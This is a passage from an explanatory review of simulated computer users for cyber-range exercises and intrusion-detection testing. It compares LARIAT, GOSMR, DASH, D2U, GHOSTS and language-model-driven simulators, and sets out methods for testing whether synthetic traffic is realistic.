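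The same paper proposed running an IDS on real traffic in a secure facility and building a statistical model of its alerts, to create artificial alerts for other researchers without releasing private traffic. These measurements could also have provided the comparison McHugh wanted, but Haines and colleagues presented the work only as a possibility. In 2003, Mell and colleagues, including three Lincoln researchers, still wrote that it might be difficult to guarantee that a test would produce the same number and type of false alarms as a real network.

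User modelling also remained unfinished. *D2U*, a later paper on emulating users from recorded data, cites a roadmap for experimental cybersecurity research. The roadmap lists LARIAT and K0ALA among existing tools but calls for better ways to observe real people and extract valid models of their behaviour.

Independent researchers have had little chance to evaluate LARIAT because, unlike the DARPA recordings, it is largely restricted to the US military. Some academic organisations can use it under certain conditions. Lincoln Laboratory later licensed the technology to SimSpace, a company that sells cyber-range products and services.

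## How do later user models choose what to do next?

LARIAT's users in 2002 followed scripts written before the run began, so nothing that happened on the network could change what they did. By 2013, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory itself considered this a serious limitation. *Modeling How Thinking About the Past and Future Impacts Network Traffic*, by Gold, Weber and colleagues, describes LARIAT's users as "simple augmented Markov models" whose control was "essentially open-loop". An open-loop model follows its script or probabilities whatever happens on the network, unlike a closed-loop model, which reacts to events. Gold and colleagues objected that open-loop users could not predict behaviour in a real crisis, when people abandon their routines. A test with such users also cannot show how much an attack, or a defence against it, disrupts people's work.

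### A Markov user when the mail server fails

A Markov model picks the next activity at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current activity. LARIAT used a related model, a Petri net, in which several tokens move randomly and independently between states. Each move can have a side effect, such as sending an email.

Suppose a simulated user has three activities and these probabilities of moving between them:

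| Current activity | Next: mail | Next: documents | Next: web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Documents | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Web | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Over a long run, the share of steps spent on each activity approaches a fixed value. If m, d and w are the shares for mail, documents and web, then w = 0.2m + 0.2d + 0.4w. The shares sum to 1, so m + d = 1 − w. This gives 0.8w = 0.2, so w is 25%. The same method gives 43% for documents, which leaves 32% for mail.

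Suppose the user starts a new activity every five minutes, and the mail server is down from ten o'clock until noon. The user starts 24 activities in that time, and about eight of them are attempts to use mail, all of which fail. After each failure, the user tries mail again with probability 0.5, the same as after a success. When the server comes back, the user sends no more mail than on any other day.

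A person would probably try two or three times and then ring the help desk, phone the recipient or send the message from a personal account. Some people would work on documents until noon and then clear the backlog, which would cause a burst of mail. A sudden move to outside mail services is benign but unusual, so it could raise false alarms in an IDS just when the defenders are trying to find out what went wrong. An IDS test with the Markov user would not include those false alarms.

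A programmer could add a state for "mail server down" with its own probabilities, but Gold and colleagues point out that this only works for failures the programmer foresees, and a network can fail in too many ways to write a response to each.

### GOSMR and the weighing of rewards

Their alternative was GOSMR (Goal-Directed Scenario Modeling Robots), which Lincoln was building to replace the Petri nets inside LARIAT. GOSMR has a separate module, called a Behavior, for each thing that might motivate a user. Whenever the user is idle, each Behavior recommends an action, along with a utility (a number for how rewarding the action is) and an estimate of when the reward will come. For example, one Behavior recommends checking messages, and its utility grows with the time since the last check. The software then picks an action at random, favouring those with higher utility:

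p(action) ∝ e^(c · utility)

The constant c controls how often the user picks something other than the best option. If c is 1 and two options differ in utility by 1, the user picks the better one 73% of the time.

The software picks a second action to follow the first, which makes a two-step plan, and then draws up another plan in the same way. It chooses between the two plans with the same formula, carries out only the first step of the chosen plan and starts again. Future rewards and costs count for less than immediate ones, according to a formula that psychologists call hyperbolic discounting:

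u(t) = u / (1 + kt)

Here u is the full utility, t is the delay and k is a constant. Suppose logging in from home takes a user 1 unit of effort and prevents a penalty of 10 units at 9 a.m. on Monday, and k is 0.5 per hour. At 10 a.m. on Saturday the penalty is 47 hours away and counts as only 0.4, so logging in isn't worth the effort. By 10 p.m. on Sunday it is 11 hours away and counts as 1.5, so the user is likely to log in. The two-step plans encourage further delay, because the effort of logging in seems smaller as a second step than as a first.

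Users can also forget a task. The chance of forgetting is lowest just after a reminder and just before the deadline, and it rises in a straight line towards the midpoint between them. Gold and colleagues chose a straight line for simplicity and had no theoretical reason for it.

They tested these ideas on logins to one organisation's virtual private network (VPN), which staff mainly used to check email from home. The records covered 3,121 users over 59 weekends. Logins declined on Saturday and spiked on Sunday night. They fitted the model to the recorded hourly login rates, then repeated this with parts of the model changed or removed. The table shows R², which is 1 for a perfect fit.

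| Model | R² |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.92 |
| Exponential instead of hyperbolic discounting | 0.81 |
| No discounting | 0.76 |
| No second step in plans | 0.71 |
| No forgetting | 0.68 |

Only the full model reproduced how suddenly logins rose on Sunday night. But Gold and colleagues measured the fit on the same data they used to adjust the parameters, and they report no test on other weekends. The full model has about ten adjustable parameters, and Gold and colleagues remark that "there will always be enough parameters to fit the data". Removing part of the model can worsen the fit simply because fewer parameters remain to adjust. The comparison with exponential discounting is fairer because that version also needs a single discount constant.

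In a second experiment, 25 GOSMR users operated real Chrome browsers on a mock social networking site, at 60 times normal speed. When the researchers doubled the effort of logging in, average traffic fell from 241 to 104 kilobytes per hour. Traffic in the busiest hour fell only from 1,238 to 976 kilobytes, which suggests that users had put off many of their logins until the last moment. Halving the effort made no significant difference. A Markov user could not have responded to either change, because its probabilities do not depend on effort. No real employees faced the changed login, so these results remain predictions.

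GOSMR can also react to failures. An action can have a justification, which is the goal it serves. For example, if a user tries to tell a colleague something through a website that is down, the software searches for another series of actions that would inform the colleague, such as using a different site. If none of the user's current actions has a justification, the software drops the task and the Behaviors recommend something else. This feature addresses the open-loop objection more directly than any other part of GOSMR, but neither experiment tested it.

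### K0ALA and the later LARIAT

Braje explains that in the later LARIAT, a modelling engine chooses the user's next task and separate programs called actuators carry it out. K0ALA, Lincoln's tool for operating applications by recognising images on the screen, is one of these actuators. It is sometimes listed with user models, but it does not decide what a user does.

If the engine calls for a visit to a website, for example, K0ALA clicks on the browser's address bar and types the address. K0ALA works through a remote-desktop connection or hardware that carries the computer's keyboard, video and mouse signals. To add an application, a developer captures images of its buttons and text boxes, attaches an action to each and combines these actions into scripts.

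The modelling engine builds complex tasks from simple ones. For example, a model of searching the web for facts can feed into a model of writing a Word document, and different combinations can represent an analyst or an intelligence officer. The engine can also respond to some failures. In Braje's example, a user who cannot send a message because the Microsoft Exchange server is down switches to webmail. The open-loop objection therefore applies less to the LARIAT of 2016 than to the version that Gold and colleagues criticised. Braje does not mention GOSMR, so it is unclear how much of GOSMR survived.

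Braje lists responding to unexpected events on the screen, such as a pop-up message, as future work. Lincoln had only begun to model "missions", in which several users work towards a shared result. In one example, staff at an air operations centre each prepare part of the daily orders for aircraft.

### DASH and its predecessor

The Information Sciences Institute (ISI) had already built simulated users that worked in teams. In *Testing Cyber Security with Simulated Humans* (2011), Blythe, Botello and colleagues gave each user goals and a library of ways to achieve them. At each step, the software either breaks a goal into smaller tasks or performs an action, then checks what has changed. The users operate real Windows software and make more mistakes as their simulated fatigue increases.

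In the test scenario, a manager divides a spreadsheet among several workers, who look up information on websites and enter it. The researchers then disabled half of the websites at random. The workers completed an average of 6 of 10 tasks before the deadline when each item was available on only one site, and 9.5 when each was available on three. Much of this gain follows from the set-up, since an item on three sites will usually still be available on at least one of them. The experiment shows that the simulated users could change their plans, but it does not show that they did so the way people would.

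In the scenario, workers also notice when an attack corrupts the spreadsheet and changes their entries. They stop work and call IT support, and so many call at once that requests pile up. An open-loop model would not produce this effect. Real employees can expose an intruder in the same way, by reporting something odd that no detector has flagged.

Blythe's later project at ISI, Deter Agents Simulating Humans (DASH), added more of the psychology behind security mistakes. It is named after DETER, a test bed for security experiments. According to DeterLab's *Human User Emulation using DASH*, each simulated user has a rational module, which plans and predicts consequences, and an instinctive module, which produces reactions that people are not usually aware of. Together, the modules can represent how tiredness, time pressure or a heavy workload leads people to make worse decisions. DASH is based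 on the idea that people sometimes think carefully about their next action but more often follow a routine (Blythe, 2016).

#### Acting on mistaken beliefs

DASH users can make predictions from wrong beliefs. In *Implementing Mental Models*, Blythe and Camp programmed eight beliefs about viruses and hackers that another researcher had found in interviews with 33 home computer users. Each belief is a set of rules about what an action would change and what an attacker might do next. The software simulates the possible outcomes of each plan under the user's beliefs, scores them and picks the best plan.

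Suppose a user is deciding whether to back up files. If the user thinks of hackers as vandals, the simulated hacker deletes files. A backup would let the user restore them, so making one is worth the effort. If the user thinks of hackers as burglars, the simulated hacker copies financial data and leaves the files alone. A backup would not help, so the user doesn't make one. Encryption, however, seems useful against burglars but pointless against vandals.

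Blythe and Camp compared the programmed beliefs with what interviewees had said about four security measures, and found broadly similar answers. One mismatch was that the programmed version did not predict that people who thought of hackers as vandals would consider it important to be careful about which websites they visited. The comparison relied on what people said in interviews, and they may behave differently at their computers.

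#### Checking the password model

In *Validating an Agent-Based Model of Human Password Behavior*, Korbar, Blythe and colleagues (2016) compared DASH with measurements from published studies. Their simulated user has accounts with 24 services, and each new password adds to the user's mental burden. When the burden passes one threshold, the user starts reusing passwords, and when it passes a higher one, the user writes them down. The user gradually forgets passwords that are rarely entered. The table shows averages over 30 runs.

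| Measure | DASH user | Expected from published studies |
|---|---|---|
| Password resets per run | 5.14 | 4.51 |
| Accounts sharing each password | 4.26 | 3.85 |
| Logins before memorising a password | 30 | 36 (median) |

The close match between the figures is weak evidence that DASH can predict behaviour, because Korbar and colleagues took some settings from published data and repeatedly adjusted the others until the results agreed with published findings. They also considered the number of resets an unreliable measure, since their simulated users eventually stop forgetting passwords, whereas real people may forget one after a long break. The simulation had only one user at a time, working with imaginary services, so it did not test whether DASH produces realistic network traffic.

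DASH can generate real traffic in a DeterLab experiment, but DeterLab has deprecated its DASH instructions and directs readers to a newer platform. USC Information Sciences Institute's *Deter Agents Simulating Humans* describes the later use of DASH's simulated users in FARM, a framework for large-scale simulations, and lists work on online social networks.

### D2U and models learned from recordings

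For *D2U*, researchers at the US Department of Energy's Oak Ridge National Laboratory recorded a real user's habits and fitted a model that could generate new days with similar patterns. They did not try to explain why people act as they do.

A small program on the user's work computer recorded twice a second which application was at the front of the screen. The analysis used 42 days of recordings from one of the paper's authors, made over about two months. The researchers reduced the data to one observation every five seconds and grouped rarely used applications into a single category. They filled long daytime gaps, when the program had stopped, with copies of the data from before and after each gap.

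#### Fitting the model

The simplest model tried was a Markov chain that picked an application for each five-second step. It switched applications far too often. If a user stays in the same application with probability p at each step, the chance of staying for k more steps is p^k, which shrinks quickly as k grows. With p = 0.9, an average visit lasts 50 seconds, and only about 1 in 300,000 lasts longer than ten minutes. Real users often switch within seconds but sometimes write in one document for an hour.

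To solve this, the researchers had the model first choose a different application and then draw the length of the visit from those recorded for that application. WinNTGen similarly used a separate distribution for pauses.

The simplest model also ignored the time of day, so it had the user log out for long periods at midday and work at odd hours. The researchers therefore sorted the recorded hours into seven groups by which applications the user had opened. To generate a day, the new model picks a group for each hour based on the groups of the previous two hours. It then fills that hour with visits to applications, using a separate model for each group.

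They also tried three ways of choosing the next application. The first was a Markov chain based on the last one or two applications. The second was a hidden Markov model, which adds unobserved states that might correspond to kinds of work. The third was a "random surfer", which sometimes jumps to any other application regardless of the current one. Combining these methods with different settings and the choices described above produced 24 versions.

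#### Replaying the actions

The fitted model writes its sequence of actions to a configuration file, and software on each real or virtual computer carries them out. Separate Python plug-ins browse the web, edit documents, send email, transfer files and run commands. The recordings contain no mouse clicks or typing, so programmers had to script the actions inside each application. The browser, for example, visits sites from a list of the 100 most popular in the US, but the recorded user's habits determine how often it opens and closes tabs.

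The software was running more than 300 simulated users in a cyber range to help evaluate defensive tools. But the configuration files for the range tests came from models of two people, both authors of the paper. Random choices make each simulated day different, but 300 users with two sets of habits are much more alike than 300 employees. Mahoney and Chan found a similar problem in the DARPA data, where a few machines simulated thousands. An anomaly detector that learns each employee's habits would have an unrealistically easy task if nearly all employees had the same habits.

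#### Judging the result by eye

The researchers evaluated the models by plotting generated days and comparing them by eye with ten recorded days. They judged that separate visit lengths and hourly groups produced the most realistic days, and that the best models were the hidden Markov models and the Markov chain that looked back two applications. The random surfer switched applications too quickly and logged out too often at midday.

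They did not score how closely the generated days matched the real ones, because they did not know which measures would capture realistic user behaviour. They also did not compare false alarms on real and simulated users. Their comparison can rule out a model that changes applications every few seconds, but it cannot show that a detector would respond to the better models as it does to real users.

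*Network Web Traffic Generator for Cyber Range Exercises*, by Javali and Revadigar, applies the same approach to web browsing with much more data and a numerical test. They trained Markov models on one million browsing sessions, with pages sorted into 17 categories such as news, sport and weather. Entropy, which is higher when the next page is harder to predict, was about the same for generated and recorded sessions. Equally unpredictable sessions can still contain different pages, so Javali and Revadigar also calculated cross-entropy, which compares the probabilities themselves, and that result was close too. Both measures cover only the order of page categories and exclude how long people spend on each page, which would matter to a detector that examines timing.

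### Hand-written models and learned models compared

Programming behaviour for DASH can take a long time, according to DeterLab, which offers a library of ready-made users to reduce the work. A learned model reduces the work of specifying what users do next, because it can get its probabilities from a short recording program. It saves little work on carrying out those actions, because someone must still write the software that operates each application. GOSMR users need a map of a website's links and forms to use it efficiently, and D2U needs a plug-in for each type of action.

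Hand-written models usually need less private data. The DASH password model used published statistics. GOSMR needed login times and the approximate locations of thousands of employees, but not the contents of their messages. D2U recorded only the names of applications and when they were in use, and published this data, which is much less sensitive than recorded traffic. Even so, the data shows when an employee arrived, took breaks and left. The Oak Ridge researchers planned to add browser logs, file access logs and screenshots, which would make the models more detailed but much harder to share.

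Neither kind of model transfers easily to another organisation. A D2U model of a researcher may be wrong for a secretary or an IT administrator, and the D2U paper expects other jobs to need different settings. An organisation could record its own staff, if they agreed. With a hand-written model, it could instead change the goals and costs. Gold and colleagues did this by keeping the values they had fitted to VPN logins and changing only the cost of logging in. That assumes people's other preferences stay the same, which nobody checked at a second organisation. In Javali and Revadigar's version, which needs no recordings, an administrator chooses a user's main interest and how often the user pursues it. This is convenient for a new website, but the traffic then reflects the administrator's guess.

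The models differ most in how they react to an attack. D2U learned from ordinary working days, so its users would carry on as normal while an attacker shut down the file server. The range's operators can send a command to interrupt a user and start another action, but then a person has to decide how the user should react. GOSMR and DASH can change a user's plans without such help, but their reactions depend on what programmers believed people would do. None of these projects compared its users with real staff during an attack or a major failure. Gold and colleagues acknowledge that traffic recordings rarely reveal what a user was trying to achieve or what they would have done if the connection had failed.

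A model learned from many of the organisation's own staff would probably be better for testing false alarms on a normal day, because it would include habits that a programmer might not think of. A goal-driven model is more useful in an exercise where attacks disrupt people's work, even if its reactions are only rough guesses. The two methods can also be combined. The DASH team planned to have people manage several passwords under time pressure, and Blythe describes using the results to learn Markov models of their behaviour.

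All these users have trouble with ordinary language. GOSMR users can exchange information in messages, but only in sentences that follow a fixed grammar. The ISI teams sent real emails over the test network, while a separate network carried their meaning in a form the software could process. D2U suggests adding language software so that simulated users could read emails and chat messages and reply realistically.

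## What do GHOSTS and language models add?

GHOSTS (General HOSTS) is an open-source program for running synthetic users, so it is available to researchers who cannot get LARIAT. It was developed by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (CMU SEI), a federally funded research centre. The institute's CERT Division had run over 125 cyber-warfare exercises for the US military since 2011 and wanted more convincing users for them. Updyke, Dobson and colleagues hoped that participants would notice no appreciable difference between people and software on the network (*GHOSTS in the Machine*, 2018). According to CMU SEI's *The GHOSTS NPC Framework*, the developers' everyday test is whether GHOSTS looks like what an observer would see over the shoulder of someone using a computer.

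That is a sensible test for an exercise with human participants. But activity that looks natural on a screen can still contain simulation artifacts.

### Agents, characters and timelines

GHOSTS consists of a central server and a client program on each simulated employee's computer. The client follows a timeline, which lists actions and when to perform them. In 2018 the client could browse the web, run commands, handle email, and create and save documents, spreadsheets and presentations. An action could be specific, such as opening a particular page, or random, and it could repeat in a loop. The clients regularly check the server for new instructions and send it a record of what they have done. During an exercise, staff can send one machine a new timeline, for example to make a simulated employee run a malicious script.

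Updyke and colleagues distinguish an agent from a non-player character (NPC), a term from games for a character that no player controls. The agent is the client software, which can perform any supported action and has no aims. The NPC is the persona it acts out, which has a job, tasks and a friendly, neutral or hostile attitude. The same agent can therefore act as an accountant on one machine and a saboteur on another, and players who investigate either will find only the employee's user account.

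GHOSTS removes one kind of clue that gave away the DARPA attacks, because the same software produces both benign and hostile actions. This applies only to attacks that GHOSTS itself carries out.

The client operates the computer's real browser instead of composing web requests itself, because Updyke and colleagues thought players would notice any shortcut. They also wanted each NPC to act only on what it could plausibly know at that point in the story, so the server tracks this throughout the exercise.

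### One simulated morning

Suppose GHOSTS simulates an accountant on a Windows computer in a cyber range. The table shows the traces each action would typically leave if the range's operators have turned on the usual logging.

| Time and action | Packets | Logs and files |
|---|---|---|
| 8:30, the account logs in | A lookup for the directory server, then login messages to it | A successful login on the workstation and matching entries on the directory server |
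| 8:40, opens a supplier's web page | A DNS lookup, a TCP connection and an encrypted page | The browser's start, its history and its stored files |
| 9:10, saves a spreadsheet to a shared folder | File-sharing messages to the file server | Excel's start, an access record on the file server and a new file with an owner and time |
| 9:40, emails a colleague | An encrypted connection to the mail server | A delivery record on the mail server and a copy in each mailbox |
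| 10:05, lists a local folder with a command | None | The command program's start and perhaps the text of the command |
| 10:15, waits until 11:00 | Only automatic messages | Only routine system entries |

Windows, Excel and the servers write these entries themselves, so the format is authentic. But Windows can also log which program started another. When a person clicks an icon, the Windows desktop usually starts the browser. With GHOSTS, the client or a helper program may start it instead, and a host-based detector could learn to treat that as a sign of harmless activity.

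The accountant is also largely an open-loop user. In Updyke and colleagues' system, a client can wait for a particular network event and then respond, but someone has to plan the response in advance.

In *Simulate user activity with the GHOSTS framework*, Cylab, a Belgian cyber-defence laboratory, describes GHOSTS as very helpful for simulating background activity. In a later demonstration, *GHOSTS v8.0 Implementation*, Cylab ran an attack amid GHOSTS activity and viewed both in Wazuh, a log-monitoring program. This confirmed that defenders can see the simulated activity, but Cylab did not compare it with real employees' activity.

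### The Cyber Forge exercises

Updyke and colleagues tried GHOSTS in three runs of the Cyber Forge exercise between December 2017 and April 2018. Each run lasted about two weeks and trained one Cyber Protection Team, a military unit that defends networks. Other people played the network's owners and the attackers, and GHOSTS ran about 100 NPCs.

The published activity figures cover 34,579 hours of NPC time, or about 346 hours for each NPC. That is roughly two weeks around the clock, so the figures probably describe a single run. The NPCs performed 1,652,958 operations, about 48 per hour each. Activity was higher at first, but staff reduced it after hearing from observers and participants. They apparently judged the right level by impression, since Updyke and colleagues don't mention a recording of a real network to compare it with.

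The clients also exchanged 3,726,842 messages with the server, more than twice the number of user operations. Updyke and colleagues say that players must not see this control traffic, but do not explain how they hid it. If it crosses the network under observation, it is a large and very regular artifact.

After each run, participants rated the exercise from 1 to 5 for realism, team training value and individual training value. Only 22 of the 62 participants returned the survey (5 of 18, 7 of 20 and 10 of 24). Updyke and colleagues report that realism was high and that higher realism scores went with higher ratings for training value.

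The scores are some evidence that trained defenders found the exercise believable after working in it for two weeks. But nearly two thirds of the participants did not answer, and those who did may have been the most enthusiastic. They rated the whole exercise, including its story and its human attackers, and there was no run without GHOSTS for comparison. The link with training value may exist only because people who enjoyed the exercise gave high marks for everything.

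People are poor judges of the details that detectors use, as researchers' early trust in the DARPA traffic showed. The survey therefore cannot show whether an IDS would raise as many false alarms on GHOSTS users as on real staff, and Updyke and colleagues did not measure this.

### Later versions

GHOSTS has since grown from a program that runs timelines into a collection of tools. Version 8 absorbed two separate modules, including Animator, which generates personas with names, careers and social ties. Carnegie Mellon University's project wiki describes two servers for the simulated users to visit. One imitates a social media site. The other, Pandora, infers what kind of content a client probably wanted and generates it on request, which is useful on a range without an internet connection.

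CMU SEI's *GHOSTS NPC Framework*, the project's 2026 README, lists version 9 as the current release. This version gives NPCs beliefs that change with experience, records of what they have learned, and relationships with each other. It also has a new control interface and can schedule automated workflows. The developers consider the server stable enough for real exercises, but some client features are still changing.

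GHOSTS has three clients. The Windows client automates Office and other desktop programs, and the developers recommend it when participants will see the screen. The Universal client also runs on Linux and macOS and supports more than 38 types of activity. The Lite client generates network traffic without opening real applications, so one computer can run hundreds of NPCs. Its design abandons the 2018 principle of always using the real program and brings back the shared network software of the DARPA test bed.

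According to the README, NPCs can reason, chat and create content using a large language model, a program that is trained on a large amount of text and responds to written prompts. A companion project called RangerAI connects GHOSTS to the model. The README calls the resulting behaviour realistic and adaptive but gives no measurements. The best evidence on what language models add comes from other projects.

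### What the model decides and what code executes

*Inducing Personality in LLM-Based Honeypot Agents* (Newsham, Hyland and Prince, Lancaster University, 2025) describes SANDMAN, which simulates employees as decoys to mislead intruders. A language model receives a personality description and a list of possible tasks, plans the day, and later writes the text of documents. Ordinary code carries out the plan in order, opening Firefox or Microsoft Word and typing the text at a human speed, with occasional mistakes.

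*Chimera* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives the model more control. It simulates a game developer, a finance company and a medical institution, each with 20 employees, for a month. For every employee, one copy of the model plans and assigns tasks, and another carries them out by calling tools for web searches, files and commands. The employees hold meetings, email each other and revise their schedules after discussions. Some also steal data or sabotage systems between their normal duties. Ordinary code runs the tools, enforces access rights and collects the logs.

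*OrgForge* (2026) takes the opposite approach. A conventional program decides every fact about a simulated company, such as who is on call and when a server failed, and the language model only writes the messages and documents. If the model also made up the facts, an email might say the server failed at ten while the incident report gave the time as noon. A tester could not tell whether the mismatch came from sabotage or a model error.

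| System | Decisions by the language model | Work by ordinary code |
|---|---|---|
| GHOSTS 9 | Chat, content and some reasoning | Timelines and the operation of applications |
| SANDMAN | The day's schedule and the text of documents | Starting tasks, operating applications and typing |
| Chimera | Plans, messages and which tool to use next | Running tools, access rights and logging |
| OrgForge | The wording of messages and documents | Events, dates and responsibilities |

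*OrgForge-IT* (2026) uses this method to create test data on employees who turn against their employer. Of its 2,904 records, 96.4% are harmless, which leaves about 105 for a detector to find. The records and their labels come from the same simulation, so they should agree, which makes scoring more reliable. However, the simulated company can still be unlike any real one.

Text from language models improves on the word-pair mail in the DARPA data. Yu and colleagues compare their data with CERT, a widely used synthetic dataset on insider threats, where an office email might contain a passage about a ballet. In theirs, an employee answers a colleague's question about a software project with a list of likely delays and what the team is doing about them. Readable mail matters when defenders read messages to investigate, or when a detector analyses their content. It makes little difference to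 a detector that sees only encrypted traffic.

### Errors, repeatability and cost

Language models can introduce artifacts of their own. Newsham and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-Turbo tended to schedule tasks in the order the prompt listed them. After they shuffled the list and added a further instruction, each task's position in the day still correlated with its position in the prompt across 500 generated schedules, with coefficients from 0.24 for lunch to 0.71 for exercise. A detector trained on such data could learn a routine that came from the prompt instead of from the employee being simulated.

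Personality descriptions changed the schedules. Conscientious users averaged 85 minutes on each block of work, compared with 64 for users without a set personality, while introverts had about half as many meetings and phone calls. These differences make the users more varied, but not necessarily more lifelike. Even users without a set personality took 41 minutes for coffee. Newsham and colleagues did not test the schedules on human observers, and they acknowledge that real people change their plans during the day.

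Chimera's employees behaved differently depending on the model that ran them. Yu and colleagues gave three models the same instructions for the game company.

| Model | Average end of day | Events | Messages between employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19:48 | 6,627 | 2,829 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19:01 | 4,522 | 349 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 22:47 | 4,735 | 390 |

The employees that DeepSeek ran sometimes worked until midnight because they kept revising a document without agreeing that it was finished. Gemini failed 22.5% of small tasks at the first attempt. About 85% of the failures came from misusing tools, such as calling one that did not exist. Developers have since replaced all these models with more capable ones, so current failure rates are probably lower. But if a company's employees all run on one model, they may still share its habits, much as D2U's 300 users shared the habits of two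 researchers.

Repeatability is also harder with a language model, because the same prompt may produce different actions each time. An experimenter could save the actions and replay them, as LARIAT does with its scripts, but the synthetic users would then stop reacting to events. Some developers still prefer conventional code. *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence* (2026) describes Droids, a lightweight simulator that borrows ideas from GHOSTS. Droids' configuration files set how often users browse or open shared files, and random delays vary the timing. The developers wanted traffic that was varied but reproducible.

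There is little evidence on cost. Yu and colleagues limited the simulation to a month partly to save time and money, and they describe the choice of model as a trade-off between quality and budget, but they give no prices. They also ran into usage limits and timeouts at the model providers. An isolated range needs either local hardware to run the model or a separate connection to the outside. If the simulated workstations contact the model over the test network, they add traffic that real employees would not produce.

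### Comparisons with real people

Yu and colleagues asked five security experts to rate the realism of 100 log entries from each dataset on a scale from 1 to 5. Chimera's data averaged 4.20, CERT's averaged 1.78, and TWOS, a dataset of real people's activity, averaged 4.25. The experts largely agreed with each other. But TWOS is a weak standard for office life, because it records student teams in a five-day competition and masks many words in their messages for privacy.

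The experts also saw only human-readable entries, such as logins and emails, and no packets or system logs. Chimera's employees work in containers, which are isolated environments that share one computer's operating-system core, so their packet headers may be as uniform as those in the DARPA data. Rating single entries also cannot reveal an implausible total. Yu and colleagues count 0.6 billion email records over about 160 working hours. Even if all three companies had run once with each model, that would be more than 20,000 records per employee per hour, so a record cannot mean a message that somebody wrote.

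They also found that four detectors did worse on Chimera's data than on CERT's. The average F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alerts that are real, was about 0.76 for Chimera and 0.93 for CERT. But harder data are not necessarily more realistic. When the researchers trained detectors on CERT and tested them on Chimera, three of the four flagged every case, and 30% of their alerts were correct, so attacks made up 30% of the test cases. This is a far higher share than any normal office would have.

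The strongest measured result for language models concerns web browsing. *Redefining Website Fingerprinting Attacks With Multiagent LLMs* (2025) trained classifiers to recognise which of five or ten websites a person was visiting from the pattern of encrypted traffic, then tested them on people who were not in the training data. Classifiers trained on language-model browsing did better than those trained on scripted browsing, despite having a fifth as much training data. This suggests that the model's browsing resembled real browsing more closely than scripted browsing did, at least in the features these classifiers used.

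In some cases, training on the model's traffic worked better than training on human traffic. The researchers suggest that this was because the simulated users explored pages that people rarely visit. Such exploration helps train a classifier, but it departs from normal behaviour, so an anomaly detector might raise false alarms. *PersonaFingerprint* (2026) gave a language model 15 personas and found that a classifier could often infer the persona from encrypted traffic. However, the model may exaggerate the differences between kinds of people, and the researchers do not claim that it imitates human behaviour perfectly.

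In *PHASE*, Lamp, Hiser and colleagues (2025) compared synthetic users with real ones more directly, but their synthetic users followed scripts and had no language model. They trained classifiers on a University of Virginia network to tell people's desktops and laptops from devices such as printers and servers, with over 90% accuracy. They then ran the Human plugin for Caldera, a security-testing program from the research organisation MITRE, on 14 virtual machines on the same network. The plugin's average scores were 0.24 to 0.31, where scores below 0.5 indicate non-human activity.

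Part of the gap may come from the virtual machines. They ran a server edition of Linux, and the classifiers relied heavily on traffic from the early morning, when few people would have been working. The scripts also mattered. When Lamp and colleagues made each user pause for an hour after a random number of tasks, the scores rose with all three classifiers.

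## How can realism be tested, and have later datasets passed?

Lamp and colleagues scored synthetic users with a classifier, but most developers have relied on weaker evidence, such as matching averages or, in D2U's case, comparing plots by eye. A tester can compare synthetic and real activity in four main ways: by single statistics, by timing and combinations of fields, with a classifier, and by counting false alarms. The methods later in this list take more work but catch differences that the earlier ones miss.

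### Four tests of increasing strength

The weakest test compares synthetic and real traffic on one statistic at a time, such as the volume of traffic or the number of client addresses. It is easy to run, and the owner of a real network can publish such counts without releasing private traffic. The test can also expose bad data. Mahoney and Chan, for example, found 29 clients in the DARPA traffic and nearly 25,000 on a real server. Passing is much weaker evidence than failing, because developers usually tune a generator to the same statistics they later report.

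A stronger test examines timing and how fields vary together. Suppose a tester samples 100 connections from a real network and 100 from a synthetic one, and records whether each was for web browsing or a backup and whether it happened during the day or at night.

| Type of connection | Real | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing by day | 45 | 25 |
| Browsing at night | 5 | 25 |
| Backup by day | 5 | 25 |
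| Backup at night | 45 | 25 |

The real and synthetic samples each have 50 browsing connections and 50 backups, and half the connections in each happen by day, so the samples match on type and time separately. But the synthetic generator chose the time and the type independently, so browsing at night makes up 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of its connections, compared with 5% of the real ones. A detector that flags browsing at night would raise five times as many false alarms on the synthetic network.

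With dozens of fields, there are too many combinations to check by hand, so a tester can instead train a classifier to tell real records from synthetic ones. If the two kinds were identical, no classifier could be right more than half the time on equal numbers of each. In the example, the best strategy is to call a connection real if it is browsing by day or a backup at night. This is correct for 90% of the real connections and 50% of the synthetic ones, or 70% overall. Larger samples make the test stricter. Among 20 independent connections from one source, about two will be unusual combinations on average if the source is real, and ten if it is synthetic. A classifier that answers "synthetic" when there are six or more will be right about 98% of the time.

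A classifier may fail to separate the two sources because it is a poor classifier or lacks the right fields. Even if it separates them, it may be using a difference that no intrusion detector would pick up.

Lamp and colleagues used a slightly different test. A high score from their classifier means only that a synthetic user looks more like a person's computer than like a printer or a server. The synthetic user could still be easy to tell from a real person. The training data covered three university terms, with each computer's day divided into 1,440 one-minute records. Lamp and colleagues then estimated how much each field contributed to the scores. At 3:31 p.m., for example, the synthetic users exchanged too little data to look human. But one of the three most influential fields overall was the number of bytes missing from the recording, so the classifier may have partly learned artifacts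 of the recording equipment rather than human behavior.

The most direct test of realism for IDS evaluation is to run the same detector, with the same settings, on real and synthetic activity and compare the false alarms. The tester should compare them rule by rule, because equal totals can have different causes. If a detector raises 50 false alarms for malformed packets on the real network and 50 for suspicious words on the synthetic one, a better word list would greatly reduce false alarms in the test without reducing them on the real network.

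This test also needs a lot of data. If false alarms occur independently, a count of 10 typically varies by about 3 from chance alone. The real network would have to produce roughly 220 false alarms before a 20% difference reached two standard deviations. Real false alarms often come in bursts, which raises the number needed. The result applies only to the detectors the tester ran.

The published papers on LARIAT, D2U and GHOSTS do not report such a comparison. Lamp and colleagues cite a review in which realistic traffic was a priority for only about 8% of cyber ranges, so most range builders may have had little reason to make the comparison.

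### Replayed and constant-rate attacks

Averages can hide differences in timing. Hussain and colleagues compared three versions of a denial-of-service attack on the DETER test bed. One was a replay of a 2002 recording in which about 140 computers flooded one victim with small reply packets. The other two were artificial attacks generated at a constant rate, one from a single machine sending 4,200 packets a second and one from ten machines sending 420 each.

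Hussain and colleagues first counted traffic second by second, and all three attacks looked like steady streams of roughly 4,200 packets per second. They then counted the packets in each millisecond.

| Packets per millisecond | One machine | Ten machines | Replayed attack |
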